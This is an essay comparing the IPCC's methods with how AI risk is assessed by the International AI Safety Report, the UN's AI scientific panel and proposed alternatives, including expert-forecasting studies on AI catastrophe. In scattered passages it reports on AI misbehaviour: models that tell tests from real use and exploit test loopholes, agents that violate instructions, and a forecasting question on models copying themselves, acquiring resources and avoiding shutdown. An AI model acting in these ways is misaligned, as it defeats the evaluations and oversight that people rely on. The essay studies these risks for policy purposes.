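| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence is different from likelihood. A meteorologist can have high confidence that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and low confidence in a forecast of a 90 per cent chance of a storm. Readers who confuse the two may take "low confidence" to mean "improbable", when it means that the authors know too little to be sure.

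"Likely" is also weaker than it sounds, because a likely range may leave as much as a third of the probability outside it. If that third splits evenly, the sea has about a one in six chance of rising above the top of the 2021 range. The format makes it easy to mistake the upper figure for the worst case and build defences only to that height.

O'Reilly, writing in De Pryck and Hulme's volume, finds that the IPCC's system favours knowledge that fits it. The guidance suggests key findings should have strong evidence, strong agreement and fairly high confidence or likelihood. By that standard, a poorly understood catastrophe is unlikely to qualify for the summary, however much damage it would do. The guidance for the Fifth Assessment Report tried to correct this by asking authors to describe the extreme ends of a distribution when those extremes matter to decisions.

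The Sixth Assessment Report (2021) went further and treated low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes as a subject in their own right. It kept the likely range for sea level and added that, with very high emissions, a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out. It gave this figure low confidence because scientists understood the ice-sheet processes so poorly. The figure drew partly on structured expert judgement, in which researchers question specialists one by one and combine their answers. The Fourth Assessment Report (2007) had said only that larger values were possible, so the 2021 figure gave coastal planners a number to work with, though they still had to read past the main range to find it.

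Governments have learned to argue in the IPCC's calibrated language. At the 2021 approval session, Saudi Arabia objected to calling human influence on warming unequivocal, and delegates kept the word but specified the atmosphere, ocean and land. Saudi Arabia also preferred "main" to "dominant", arguing that "dominant" was not a calibrated term. Germany, by contrast, asked why the statement that land would continue to warm more than the ocean was rated "virtually certain" rather than stated as fact. The authors replied that natural variability could temporarily mask the difference. Exact definitions let the authors answer such objections on the merits, but they also give delegations a respectable reason to reopen almost any sentence.

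### Whether an assessment needs consensus

Supporters of consensus argue that scientists earn more trust by speaking with one voice than by listing their separate opinions. To these supporters, visible disagreement suggests that the experts have not finished their work or that personal values have affected their reasoning. In 1990, John Houghton, who co-chaired the first report on the physical science, cited the high degree of agreement among its authors and reviewers as grounds for calling it authoritative. He also acknowledged that the report could not accommodate the opinions of a minority.

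Hulme points out that many of the IPCC's opponents also assume that good science must end in unanimity. On that assumption, one qualified dissenter is enough to discredit the result. A body that bases its authority on agreement therefore gives its critics an incentive to produce dissenters and its authors an incentive to hide their doubts. Hulme cites the philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore, who warn that a group may agree too early to protect its authority.

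Curry and the climate scientist Peter Webster went further in 2013, arguing that seeking consensus creates and amplifies bias, and that the IPCC should abandon it in favour of open debate of the arguments. Curry has long thought the IPCC too confident about the human share of recent warming, so she worries about the opposite error from Brysse and colleagues. Both could be right about the pressure to conform, because its direction depends on what a group already believes. The pressure is therefore a reason to check each finding separately, but it is weak evidence that the reports generally err in one direction.

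Hulme would keep the institution and change its methods. He suggests voting, expert elicitation (asking specialists individually for their estimates) and more use of minority reports, which the IPCC's rules already permit for summaries. These methods would give different results for the five experts. Three of them accept that the limit is at least 1 metre, so a majority vote would produce 1.0, which is closer to the mean than the unanimous 0.6 but still leaves out the 2.0 estimate. Elicitation would show all five estimates. A minority report would show the 2.0 only if the expert who holds it were willing to dissent alone in public, which fear of attack would discourage.

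One argument for voting is that courts and parliaments carry authority without unanimity. Their example suggests that people can accept a fair procedure even when they dislike its result. But an assessment, unlike a court, doesn't have to reach a verdict. A planner can use five separate estimates, and loses information when the experts combine them into one.

It is unclear how much trust a single message earns. Deryugina and Shurchkov's experiment suggests that the message can persuade, but it did not compare agreement with a candid account of disagreement. Hulme expects the answer to vary by country, so what works in Germany may fail in the United States. Opponents' use of uncertainty complicates the matter. An essay on climate politics in Asterisk argues that uncertainty is itself a good reason to cut emissions, but that activists and scholars have come to treat emphasis on it as a form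 of denial. Scientists who fear that label may keep quiet about what they do not know, even when saying so would strengthen the case for acting.

The philosopher Boaz Miller argues that agreement deserves trust when the experts share standards of evidence, separate lines of evidence support the same conclusion, and the people who agree come from varied social backgrounds. The finding that humans are warming the climate meets the second condition well, since temperature records, physical theory and past climates all support it. In 2007, the evidence on the future of the ice sheets did not meet that condition, because models and observations conflicted. A consensus statement therefore suited the question of human influence, but readers needed to see the disagreement about the ice sheets.

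Oppenheimer and colleagues credit the IPCC's early consensus with helping to bring about the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol, but argue that once governments accepted the basic science, exploring uncertainty fully became more useful to them. They proposed shorter reports on particular dangers, perhaps written by competing teams, with full assessments no more than once a decade. The IPCC published a special report on the ocean and ice in 2019, but a single author team wrote it, and governments approved its summary line by line.

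## Whether governments should approve AI risk assessments

Two international bodies already publish assessments of AI risk, and scientists decide the final text of both. Governments commissioned one assessment and appointed the members of the body that writes the other, but they approve neither. An "IPCC for AI" in which governments approve the summary line by line would therefore give them a power they have not had so far.

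### Who decides the text of the International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. With the support of 28 countries and the EU, it commissioned a report on what scientists know about the risks of advanced AI and asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report.

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) describe the rules for the interim version of May 2024 in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Britain set the procedures alone and gave the chair full editorial control. Representatives of thirty nations, the EU and the UN sat on an advisory panel and could comment on drafts and record dissent. The Irish representative objected on record that the general tone was "excessively negative". An objection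 to tone could have taken up a whole night in an IPCC approval session, but here the chair still decided the text.

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, according to the UK government's notice on the report, which describes the panel's role as advising the chair. The second came out in February 2026. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to the advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts together had "full discretion" over the content.

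By nominating an adviser, the countries on that list agreed that the report is worth advising on. They did not accept its findings, and they consented to even less than a government does when it lets an IPCC summary pass without objecting. Both supporters and critics could easily overstate what the list means.

### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, under rules set out in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Secretary-General recommends 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them to serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

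The resolution asks for one report a year and includes no step for governments to approve it. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel says its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". Governments can give their views to the panel's co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel also presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and other groups.

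More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's 40 candidates by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the UN record of the meeting. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States had asked for the vote and strongly objected to the panel's creation. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to The Republic.

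Less than six months earlier, under the same president, the United States had let the resolution that created the panel pass by consensus. Its consent in 2025, like its approval of the 1.5°C summary in 2018, was a poor guide to its views.

In March 2026 the panel's members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio therefore helps lead both assessments. This may keep them from contradicting each other by accident, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected bodies would be.

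### The panel's first report

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The FAQ had announced an "inaugural annual report" for that meeting, but the panel called its report preliminary. The United Nations (2026) said the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights, child safety and governance. The panel finds that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to measure or govern them. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. It also warns that scientists cannot guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act on their own, will obey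 instructions, and that evidence of agents violating instructions is growing.

Much of the report concerns people who use AI but have no part in building it. Current systems offer little or no support for most of the world's more than 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel also lists questions it cannot yet answer confidently, such as how AI will affect employment and how much it helps people make biological weapons.

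Its central argument is that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because if they wait for good evidence, it may arrive too late to act on. The panel cites Bengio's other report for this point.

Members of the UN's AI panel call its preliminary report a "broad consensus" and do not expect any one of them to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel smoothed over disagreement, although its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea of it. The IPCC's 2007 sea-level range drew a similar complaint, and there scientists, not governments, had settled on the numbers. Keeping governments away from the text removes their pressure to agree, but not the pressure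 among scientists.

Tucker and colleagues also call it unclear whether governments filter what the panel writes. The resolution and the FAQ largely answer this, since governments have no formal say over the wording, but they can influence the panel in other ways. Before the panel existed, governments used the resolution to exclude military uses of AI, one of the most sensitive subjects. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund help fund the panel's work, though the report doesn't give the amounts. The Assembly can also decide whether the panel continues.

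### Three views of what to copy

The Carnegie paper dates from August 2024, when the UN had not yet settled on a design. It grew out of an expert workshop held the month before. Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could be inclusive, fast, scientifically rigorous and politically accepted at once, and recommended two:

- a UN process in which scientists and governments write broad reports together over several years, on the model of the IPCC
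- an annual report on the risks of advanced AI, with independent scientists in editorial control and governments limited to such matters as endorsing its scope

They expected the UN reports to be slow and less independent, but thought this acceptable because the other report would make up for it. They warned that a UN process led only by scientists might dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government.

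The UN then built something close to what they had warned against. Both existing assessments now belong to the independent half of the Carnegie plan, and nobody has built the other half. The fear of dilution has not clearly come true, since Tucker and colleagues criticize the panel for giving too much prominence to the most advanced systems and to catastrophic risk. The fear about legitimacy looks better founded, given the American vote, though the United States has also left the IPCC, even though it could contest every line there.

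In April 2025, during the UN negotiations, Morse, Trager and Lall of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative suggested a way to give governments some control without the IPCC's consensus rule. Their *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) would have had the General Assembly elect a council of 40 states. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government would draft the annual report. The council could change the wording only by a two-thirds majority, and any member state could add a footnote of dissent. The council would also approve the whole report, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus.

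If all 40 states voted, an amendment would need 27 votes, so 14 states could protect the experts' wording. A single delegation could not get a sentence removed by holding out until the others gave in. However, 14 states could also block approval of the report, which would give them bargaining power even when they lacked the votes to amend it.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute opposed the idea soon after the Bletchley summit in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. It repeated charges that the IPCC exaggerates dangers, pushes scientists to conform, and lets governments fill author teams with people who share their politics. It also warned that a panel on AI could go on to approve new models before release.

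The first charge conflicts with the IPCC's record on sea level. The other two deserve an answer, but neither is about line-by-line approval, and a body can have both problems without it. The UN panel may be more exposed to political appointments than the IPCC, because the General Assembly votes on the panel's members, whereas a Bureau of scientists selects the IPCC's authors. The panel's open call and its limit of two members per nationality make it harder for any one government to exploit this. The worry about approving models has not come true, since the UN panel cannot set or enforce rules.

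The table compares the arrangements, including two that Pouget and colleagues considered as alternatives to the IPCC's: the UN's biodiversity panel (IPBES) and its committee on atomic radiation (UNSCEAR).

| Body | What governments may do to the text | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Review drafts and approve the summary line by line | Governments, in consultation with authors |
| IPBES | Approve the summary, usually in less detail | Governments, with experts responsible for the evidence |
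| UNSCEAR | Review drafts | Scientists |
| International AI Safety Report | Nominate advisers, who comment and may dissent | The chair and the expert writers |
| UN panel on AI | Give views to the co-chairs | The 40 members |
| Oxford proposal | Amend by a two-thirds vote, or dissent in a footnote | Experts, unless two-thirds of the council overrule them |

### Ownership where no treaty awaits

The main argument for approval is that it gives governments ownership of the findings. This matters in climate politics because a government might otherwise reopen the science during treaty talks. AI has no equivalent talks. The Global Dialogue is not a regulatory body, and its main written product is a summary by its co-chairs. If a government approved a finding on AI in July, there would be few later occasions to hold it to that finding.

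Having no treaty to negotiate weakens the case for government approval of AI risk assessments, but it would also give governments less reason to delete accurate figures than they had in Berlin in 2014. The IPCC's history offers some support for this. Governments approved its first summary of the physical science in three days, before the climate convention existed, and approval sessions became more contentious as more depended on them.

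Supporters of approval can also point out that the IPCC's first report preceded the climate convention and helped prepare the ground for it. An approved report on AI might likewise help make a treaty possible. Pouget and colleagues similarly argue that building consensus is valuable in itself, because the officials involved also take part in other talks. This might first matter in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. Such understandings would fall far short of a treaty, but officials who had gone through the evidence together might find them easier to reach.

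Approval is only one way to involve officials, and perhaps not the best one. Governments review drafts from UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, but do not approve its reports. The committee's authority rests partly on General Assembly resolutions that acknowledge the reports. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this would work for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and only 31 countries sit on the committee. An Assembly resolution on an AI report could also lead to a dispute like the one in 2018, when governments disagreed over whether to "welcome" or "note" the IPCC's 1.5°C report. But a dispute over a separate resolution would leave the findings as the scientists wrote them.

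### What designers of a health panel took from the IPCC

Governments and researchers have faced the same choice over antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them. In *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, a working paper for the Center for Global Development, Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) asked what a new panel on the subject should copy from the IPCC. They drew on Hughes's research on the IPCC since 2008 and on interviews and roundtables with IPCC participants and researchers, in which 14 of the 28 people invited took part.

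Their first lesson is that the people who must act on an assessment should help to produce it. They count government approval as part of this, but their evidence suggests much of the benefit comes before approval. Officials who comment on a draft have to read it, consult other ministries and work out a national position. One roundtable participant, Hermansen, said this already creates ownership of the result. Other participants thought it might be enough for governments to approve the outline and review the drafts. De Pryck suggested this could let the authors make the final decision on recommendations.

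Fourteen people who know the IPCC well are a good source of ideas, but their views are weak evidence that those ideas would work. No otherwise identical panel exists in which governments only review drafts, so they had nothing to compare the IPCC with. Notably, though, people with long experience of the IPCC were willing to consider dropping government approval, its most famous step.

The second lesson is that poorer countries are not on an equal footing even though the IPCC's trust fund pays for their delegates to travel. Some delegates have had to leave before the end when an approval session overran. Hughes and colleagues also found that it matters which ministry a government's delegate comes from, because the delegate has to coordinate the response at home. This problem would be worse for a panel on AI, because its subject spreads across ministries of technology, trade, labour, health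 and education, and most of them have no official whose job is to follow it.

The lesson about involving the people who must act applies only partly to AI. Governments run or regulate the hospitals, pharmacies and farms that use antibiotics, so a health ministry that approves a finding can act on it. With the most advanced AI, a few companies decide what to build, and only the governments that have authority over those companies can easily stop them. Most governments that approved a finding about controlling AI agents would have no such agents under their authority. They could do much more about translation errors in clinics or chatbots used by children, because they decide what their hospitals buy and what their schools allow. The argument for government ownership of findings is therefore stronger for the broad UN report than for a report on advanced systems. This fits the Carnegie division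 of labour quite well.

### Whether approval could keep up

Opponents of approval often point to the IPCC's reporting cycle, which takes five to seven years. The biodiversity panel takes about three years, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The UN panel on AI wrote its preliminary report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings.

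But most of that difference isn't caused by approval. The IPCC's approval session takes a week or two, after years of writing long chapters, reviewing drafts and waiting for the scientific literature. A body that wrote short annual reports could add a government review and a vote and still take far less time than the IPCC. Morse and colleagues planned for this by having working groups publish findings every six months, which the experts would then combine into the annual report. Because the working groups' drafts would already be public, readers could easily spot any sentence the council changed.

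Government review and approval might add six months to an assessment. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, agents at the time of publication could handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those reported in the draft. Over a three-year process, that length would double five to nine times, and a measurement from the first year would be useless as a guide to current systems. The doubling rate was measured on certain software tasks and may not hold, but it would have to slow a great deal before such findings could stay current through a multi-year process.

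Other findings stay current much longer. In six months, AI models will probably still perform worse in Tigrinya than in English, and most countries will probably still have too few people who can evaluate advanced models. The panel also expects to publish short briefs between reports. An approved summary limited to subjects that change more slowly would lose little by arriving late, provided that governments did not exploit the delay.

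Governments are deadlocked over the timetable for the IPCC's next reports. The General Assembly avoided this problem for the AI panel by requiring an annual report in its resolution, and the panel can publish without anyone's permission. Requiring approval by consensus would bring the problem back, because a government that disliked a finding could prolong the session past the date of the Global Dialogue. The two-thirds vote in the Oxford proposal would at least let the other governments finish.

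### Who would gain influence over the wording

The remaining worry is that approval would give more influence to the countries whose companies the report is about. The panel puts the American share of computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, and finds that companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. It warns that such concentration could undermine democratic accountability. In an approval session, some governments would probably want that warning removed, as some did with the 2014 figures on emissions by country income, even if nobody had shown it was false.

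Under a consensus rule, the two host countries, the United States and China, would have a large advantage. The panel finds that most governments lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models, so they could not contest a technical objection on its merits. An American or Chinese delegation could bring specialists who had worked with those models. Crippa and Bayer find that IPCC authors accept more comments from countries with more authors on the team, which suggests a similar advantage, although the limit of two panel members per nationality would weaken that effect here.

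Approval by vote would shift the advantage to larger blocs of countries. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, reports that the bloc wanted governments to have a channel for guiding the panel's administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries firmly opposed any such channel. One would expect the opposite if government involvement mainly benefited the states that host AI developers.

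The Oxford council shows why. The bloc's 134 members are about 69 per cent of the Assembly's 193, so a council that mirrored the Assembly would give them roughly 28 of its 40 seats, one more than they would need to amend the text. Morse and colleagues wanted to reserve some seats by region and routinely include the leading AI countries, which might give the bloc fewer seats. The bloc includes countries with growing AI industries and others with hardly any, so it would not vote together on everything. But it might well do so on a question such as who benefits from AI, and the experts' wording would then depend on the bloc's approval.

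Neither rule guarantees that the host countries would take part. The United States voted against the panel's members, and it left the IPCC although it had more influence there than almost any other government. If it stayed away from an approval session on AI, China would be the only government present with authority over a large share of the leading developers, which would be little better for anyone worried about capture.

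The United States also has less need to influence the text than most governments. Tucker and colleagues describe a Commerce Department directive of June 2026 that compelled the American company Anthropic to disable two of its most capable models worldwide for 18 days. A government that can do this has direct power over the technology, regardless of what an international panel writes about it.

For countries without such power, the question of approval will come up again soon, because the resolution allows the General Assembly to decide on the panel's future when it reviews its digital agreements in 2027. Governments that dislike what the panel writes can complain to its co-chairs, withhold money or vote against renewing its mandate. Letting them record dissent in a footnote would give them a milder way to object, which may make the panel safer.

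## Which working methods could be used in AI risk assessment

An AI panel could copy most of the IPCC's working methods without giving governments a say over the wording. Five of them might help opponents learn from each other, or at least improve the text: open review, calibrated language, a record of minority views, the use of company experts, and repeated assessment cycles. The IPCC developed these methods in a field with a large published literature and measurements that outsiders could check. AI research has less of both, so a panel would need to check whether the conditions that made each method work also hold for AI.

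### Open review with published replies

The IPCC's open review lets scientists whom the Bureau did not select as authors object to a draft, and authors must consider their comments. The IPCC also publishes the comments, so outsiders such as Crippa and Bayer can study how authors handled them. Review works best when reviewers can read the authors' sources. IPCC authors draw on published literature, so a reviewer who doubts a sentence can usually look up its source.

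The literature on AI is large but uneven. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani (2025) notes that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, while evidence on what people use AI models for remains minimal. He adds that the International AI Safety Report accepts sources that have not passed peer review. Its writers choose them for their originality, their impact and their openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. This is sensible in a fast-moving field, but the writers must then do quality control that they would otherwise share with journals, so it is more important that others check their choices.

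According to Bengio and colleagues, outside specialists review early drafts of the report, and then the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society review a consolidated draft. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate". Bengio and colleagues do not mention publishing the comments or the writers' replies. Five of the reviewing organisations, including the Carnegie Endowment and the French non-profit SaferAI, also have staff on the writing team. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but without published replies readers cannot check whether the writers favoured their colleagues' comments.

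An annual report may not leave enough time to reply to every review comment. Governments alone sent nearly 5,000 comments on the IPCC's 2022 mitigation summary. An AI panel could publish replies only to comments that dispute a main finding, which are the most likely to come from an opponent.

### Fixed terms for confidence and probability

In 2021, the IPCC used calibrated language to give a figure for extreme sea-level rise while assigning it low confidence. The method works only if authors can judge how good the evidence is. To attach a probability, they also need something like a long record, a model they trust or a survey of specialists.

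AI researchers can measure how well a system performs a defined task, but it is less clear what the result means. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", because tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Models now also more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Outsiders could therefore repeat a test, get the same result and still be wrong about how the model behaves elsewhere. Richard Muller did not have to account for such changes in behaviour when he reanalysed the temperature records, because thermometers do not work differently when they are being tested.

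Outsiders may also lose access to the system they want to test, as they did when the US government made Anthropic disable two of its models in June 2026.

For many AI risks, then, an assessment can say how strong the evidence is before it can give a probability. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes asking experts two separate questions, how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers give a lower and an upper bound, called belief and plausibility:

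belief = strength of evidence for the risk

plausibility = 1 − strength of evidence against it

Suppose one expert puts the evidence for a risk at 0.10 and the evidence against it at 0.88, so her range runs from 10 to 12 per cent. Another also puts the evidence for it at 0.10 but the evidence against it at only 0.30, so his range runs from 10 to 70 per cent. Both might say 10 per cent if asked for a single number, and an assessment that reported only that number would hide the fact that the second expert is very uncertain.

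The summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report says that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, and that it is "plausible" that progress by 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. It attaches no probability to either word. Elsewhere, the report includes forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, and four scenarios from the OECD. These are more informative than words like "likely" and "plausible", but defining those words as well would take very little effort.

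### A record of minority views

The IPCC's rules required authors to describe controversial views, but the summary still left out Lindzen's criticisms of models. The method depends on dissenters who have put their case in writing and are willing to stand by it.

AI meets this condition fairly well, because its experts regularly argue in public. The senior advisers to the 2026 report included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is better understood as a normal technology. Some disagreements appear in the text. For example, the summary reports that some economists expect new work to offset job losses, while others think automation could significantly reduce employment and wages.

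The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or any particular contributor. This lets people with opposed views work on one document, but readers cannot tell whether three or forty of the roughly 100 experts reject a given finding.

An anonymous count would show how many experts disagree with each main finding. After the text is final, each expert could mark every main finding as too strong, about right or too weak, and the panel could print the totals beside it. Dissenting this way would take less courage than signing a minority report. One objection is that votes don't settle scientific questions, and that a labour economist's opinion of a finding on biological weapons is worth little. The panel could ask experts to skip findings outside their field, though some would not.

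### Company experts

The IPCC could have managed without Exxon's scientists, since academic scientists made similarly accurate forecasts from the same physics and public data. An assessment can treat company experts as ordinary participants when outsiders can produce the same evidence.

Assessors of AI risk often cannot check the evidence themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An assessor can read what a company publishes about such a test but usually cannot rerun it with the safeguards switched off. Much of the 2026 report's information about criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks also comes from the security analyses of AI companies,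 which can see customer behaviour that others cannot.

Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 report, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. No one on the writing team is listed as working for any of these five. This division seems right, since a company's engineers can correct errors in the draft without controlling its conclusions. But a reviewer may not be free to mention an unpublished result that contradicts the draft, so the writers can't take a reviewer's silence as agreement.

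It would also help if the panel asked each company whether it has unpublished results relevant to a finding, even if the company will not share them. The panel could mark findings that rest only on what companies have said about themselves. The IPCC had little need for such labels, because few of its main findings depended on such statements.

Company experts could still learn from the other reviewers but, as Bernstein's edited primer showed, their employers might not change their public statements as a result.

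### Repeated cycles

Later IPCC reports corrected how earlier ones treated ice sheets, though authors may also have stayed too close to the earlier numbers. Repeating an assessment helps most when each report covers the same questions as the last and the answers change more slowly than new reports are published.

The AI reports come out much faster than the IPCC's, with four documents in about thirteen months. A full edition appeared in January 2025. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), which covered technical safeguards and risk management, came out that November and was the second update since then, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025). The next full edition followed in February 2026.

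Even this may be too slow for some findings. The February 2026 edition, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, reported that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. At that pace, the figure would have passed 50 minutes by June 2026, four months after the report came out.

Judgements expressed in words also become outdated, and this is harder to notice. According to the same edition, current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. In July the UN panel reported growing evidence of agents violating instructions. Both statements may be true, since an agent can disobey without being able to escape, but a minister who quoted the first in August without its date would give a misleading picture.

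The 2025 report covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 report left them out, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. Readers therefore can't use the series to follow those subjects.

Assessment cycles could check AI forecasts soon after they are made, which they rarely did for climate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament of 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in predicting world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had been resolved. The institute found that the two groups had been about equally accurate and that both had underestimated AI progress. Similarly, in a survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

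Scoring the two camps' predictions has not so far shown which one deserves more trust. They may not disagree much about the next two or three years. If so, an assessment would have to look for the questions on which they do disagree.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute searched for such questions in spring 2023. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the institute's 2022 tournament had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but neither side materially changed the other's views. Critics suggested that the participants had not really engaged with each other. The follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), tested that explanation in an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents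 carry out together under agreed rules.

The study involved 22 people. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended some of them. For eight weeks the two groups debated on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change someone's mind about the long-term risk.

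They estimated the probability that, before 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians narrowed by a fifth, much like the gap between policymakers' answers and the climate forecast in Paris. Nearly all the movement came from the concerned side, where six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously, and GPT-4 had come out just before the study began. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans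 arrived. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, and their median rose while their mean fell slightly.

This is very little cross-coalition learning by the definition of the term, and it is hard to say how little because the researchers describe no comparison group that made the same forecasts without the debate.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the first, that the groups misunderstood each other, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments in terms close to the other's own. A few participants still complained of being misunderstood.

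The second was that the groups expected different things in the near future. The best crux they found explained only about 5 per cent of the gap. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. One typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2 per cent and a concerned participant at 22.9, started 22.7 points apart. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become more worried and the sceptic would barely change their estimate, while a no would narrow it to about 19. The pair's combined chance of a yes was 22 per cent, so the expected gap was roughly 21.7 points, one point narrower than at the start.

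The groups agreed more about the distant future. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40 per cent to a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at most mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

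The last explanation was a difference in worldview. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. They also disagreed about whom to believe. The concerned group said it would matter a great deal if several well-known AI safety researchers became much less worried, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it would not change their forecast at all. Lahsen's meteorologists and modellers were similarly divided over what counts as evidence, and the framework predicts that a forum will struggle when its members don't share standards.

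A panel could easily hide this disagreement by using the IPCC's vocabulary. The IPCC defines "unlikely" as a probability from 0 to 33 per cent, so the median sceptic and the median concerned participant could both have signed a sentence calling catastrophe unlikely, even though their estimates differed by a factor of more than 160.

The study is small, predates most of the systems now in use, and relied on paid participants whom the organisers picked partly for being collaborative. Nobody seems to have asked the same 22 people again.

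### A proposal for the field's main conference

Bommasani thinks AI needs a dedicated venue for building scientific consensus, and proposes NeurIPS. He argues that bodies such as the International AI Safety Report gather evidence, but nobody works on turning it into agreement. He wrote this before the UN created its panel, which had narrowed the gap by the time the paper came out. Bommasani belongs to the safety report's writing group, which may explain his high opinion of the report but also means he knows how much work it involves.

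He suggests three cheap pilots: a standing working group to discuss disputed questions all year, a special track for papers that work towards agreement, and debates at the conference, with surveys of researchers before and after. His two examples of suitable topics are technical: which evaluations of AI models policymakers should trust, and which models should fall under a rule, including whether the computing power used in training is a good way to decide, as in the Biden administration's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

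These are secondary beliefs in the advocacy coalition framework, which predicts that rivals will learn most easily about them. Bommasani deliberately leaves out whether governments should regulate AI now. NeurIPS also has the prestige that a professional forum requires. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and many attendees' careers depend on the conference.

He expects some researchers to object that policy is not the conference's business, and replies that the conference already publishes work on policy and has always widened its scope. He expects others to object that the field is too divided, and replies that climate scientists also disagreed sharply at first. The second reply is weaker because climate scientists were waiting for observations that eventually arrived, whereas the METR question might close a twentieth of the gap by 2030.

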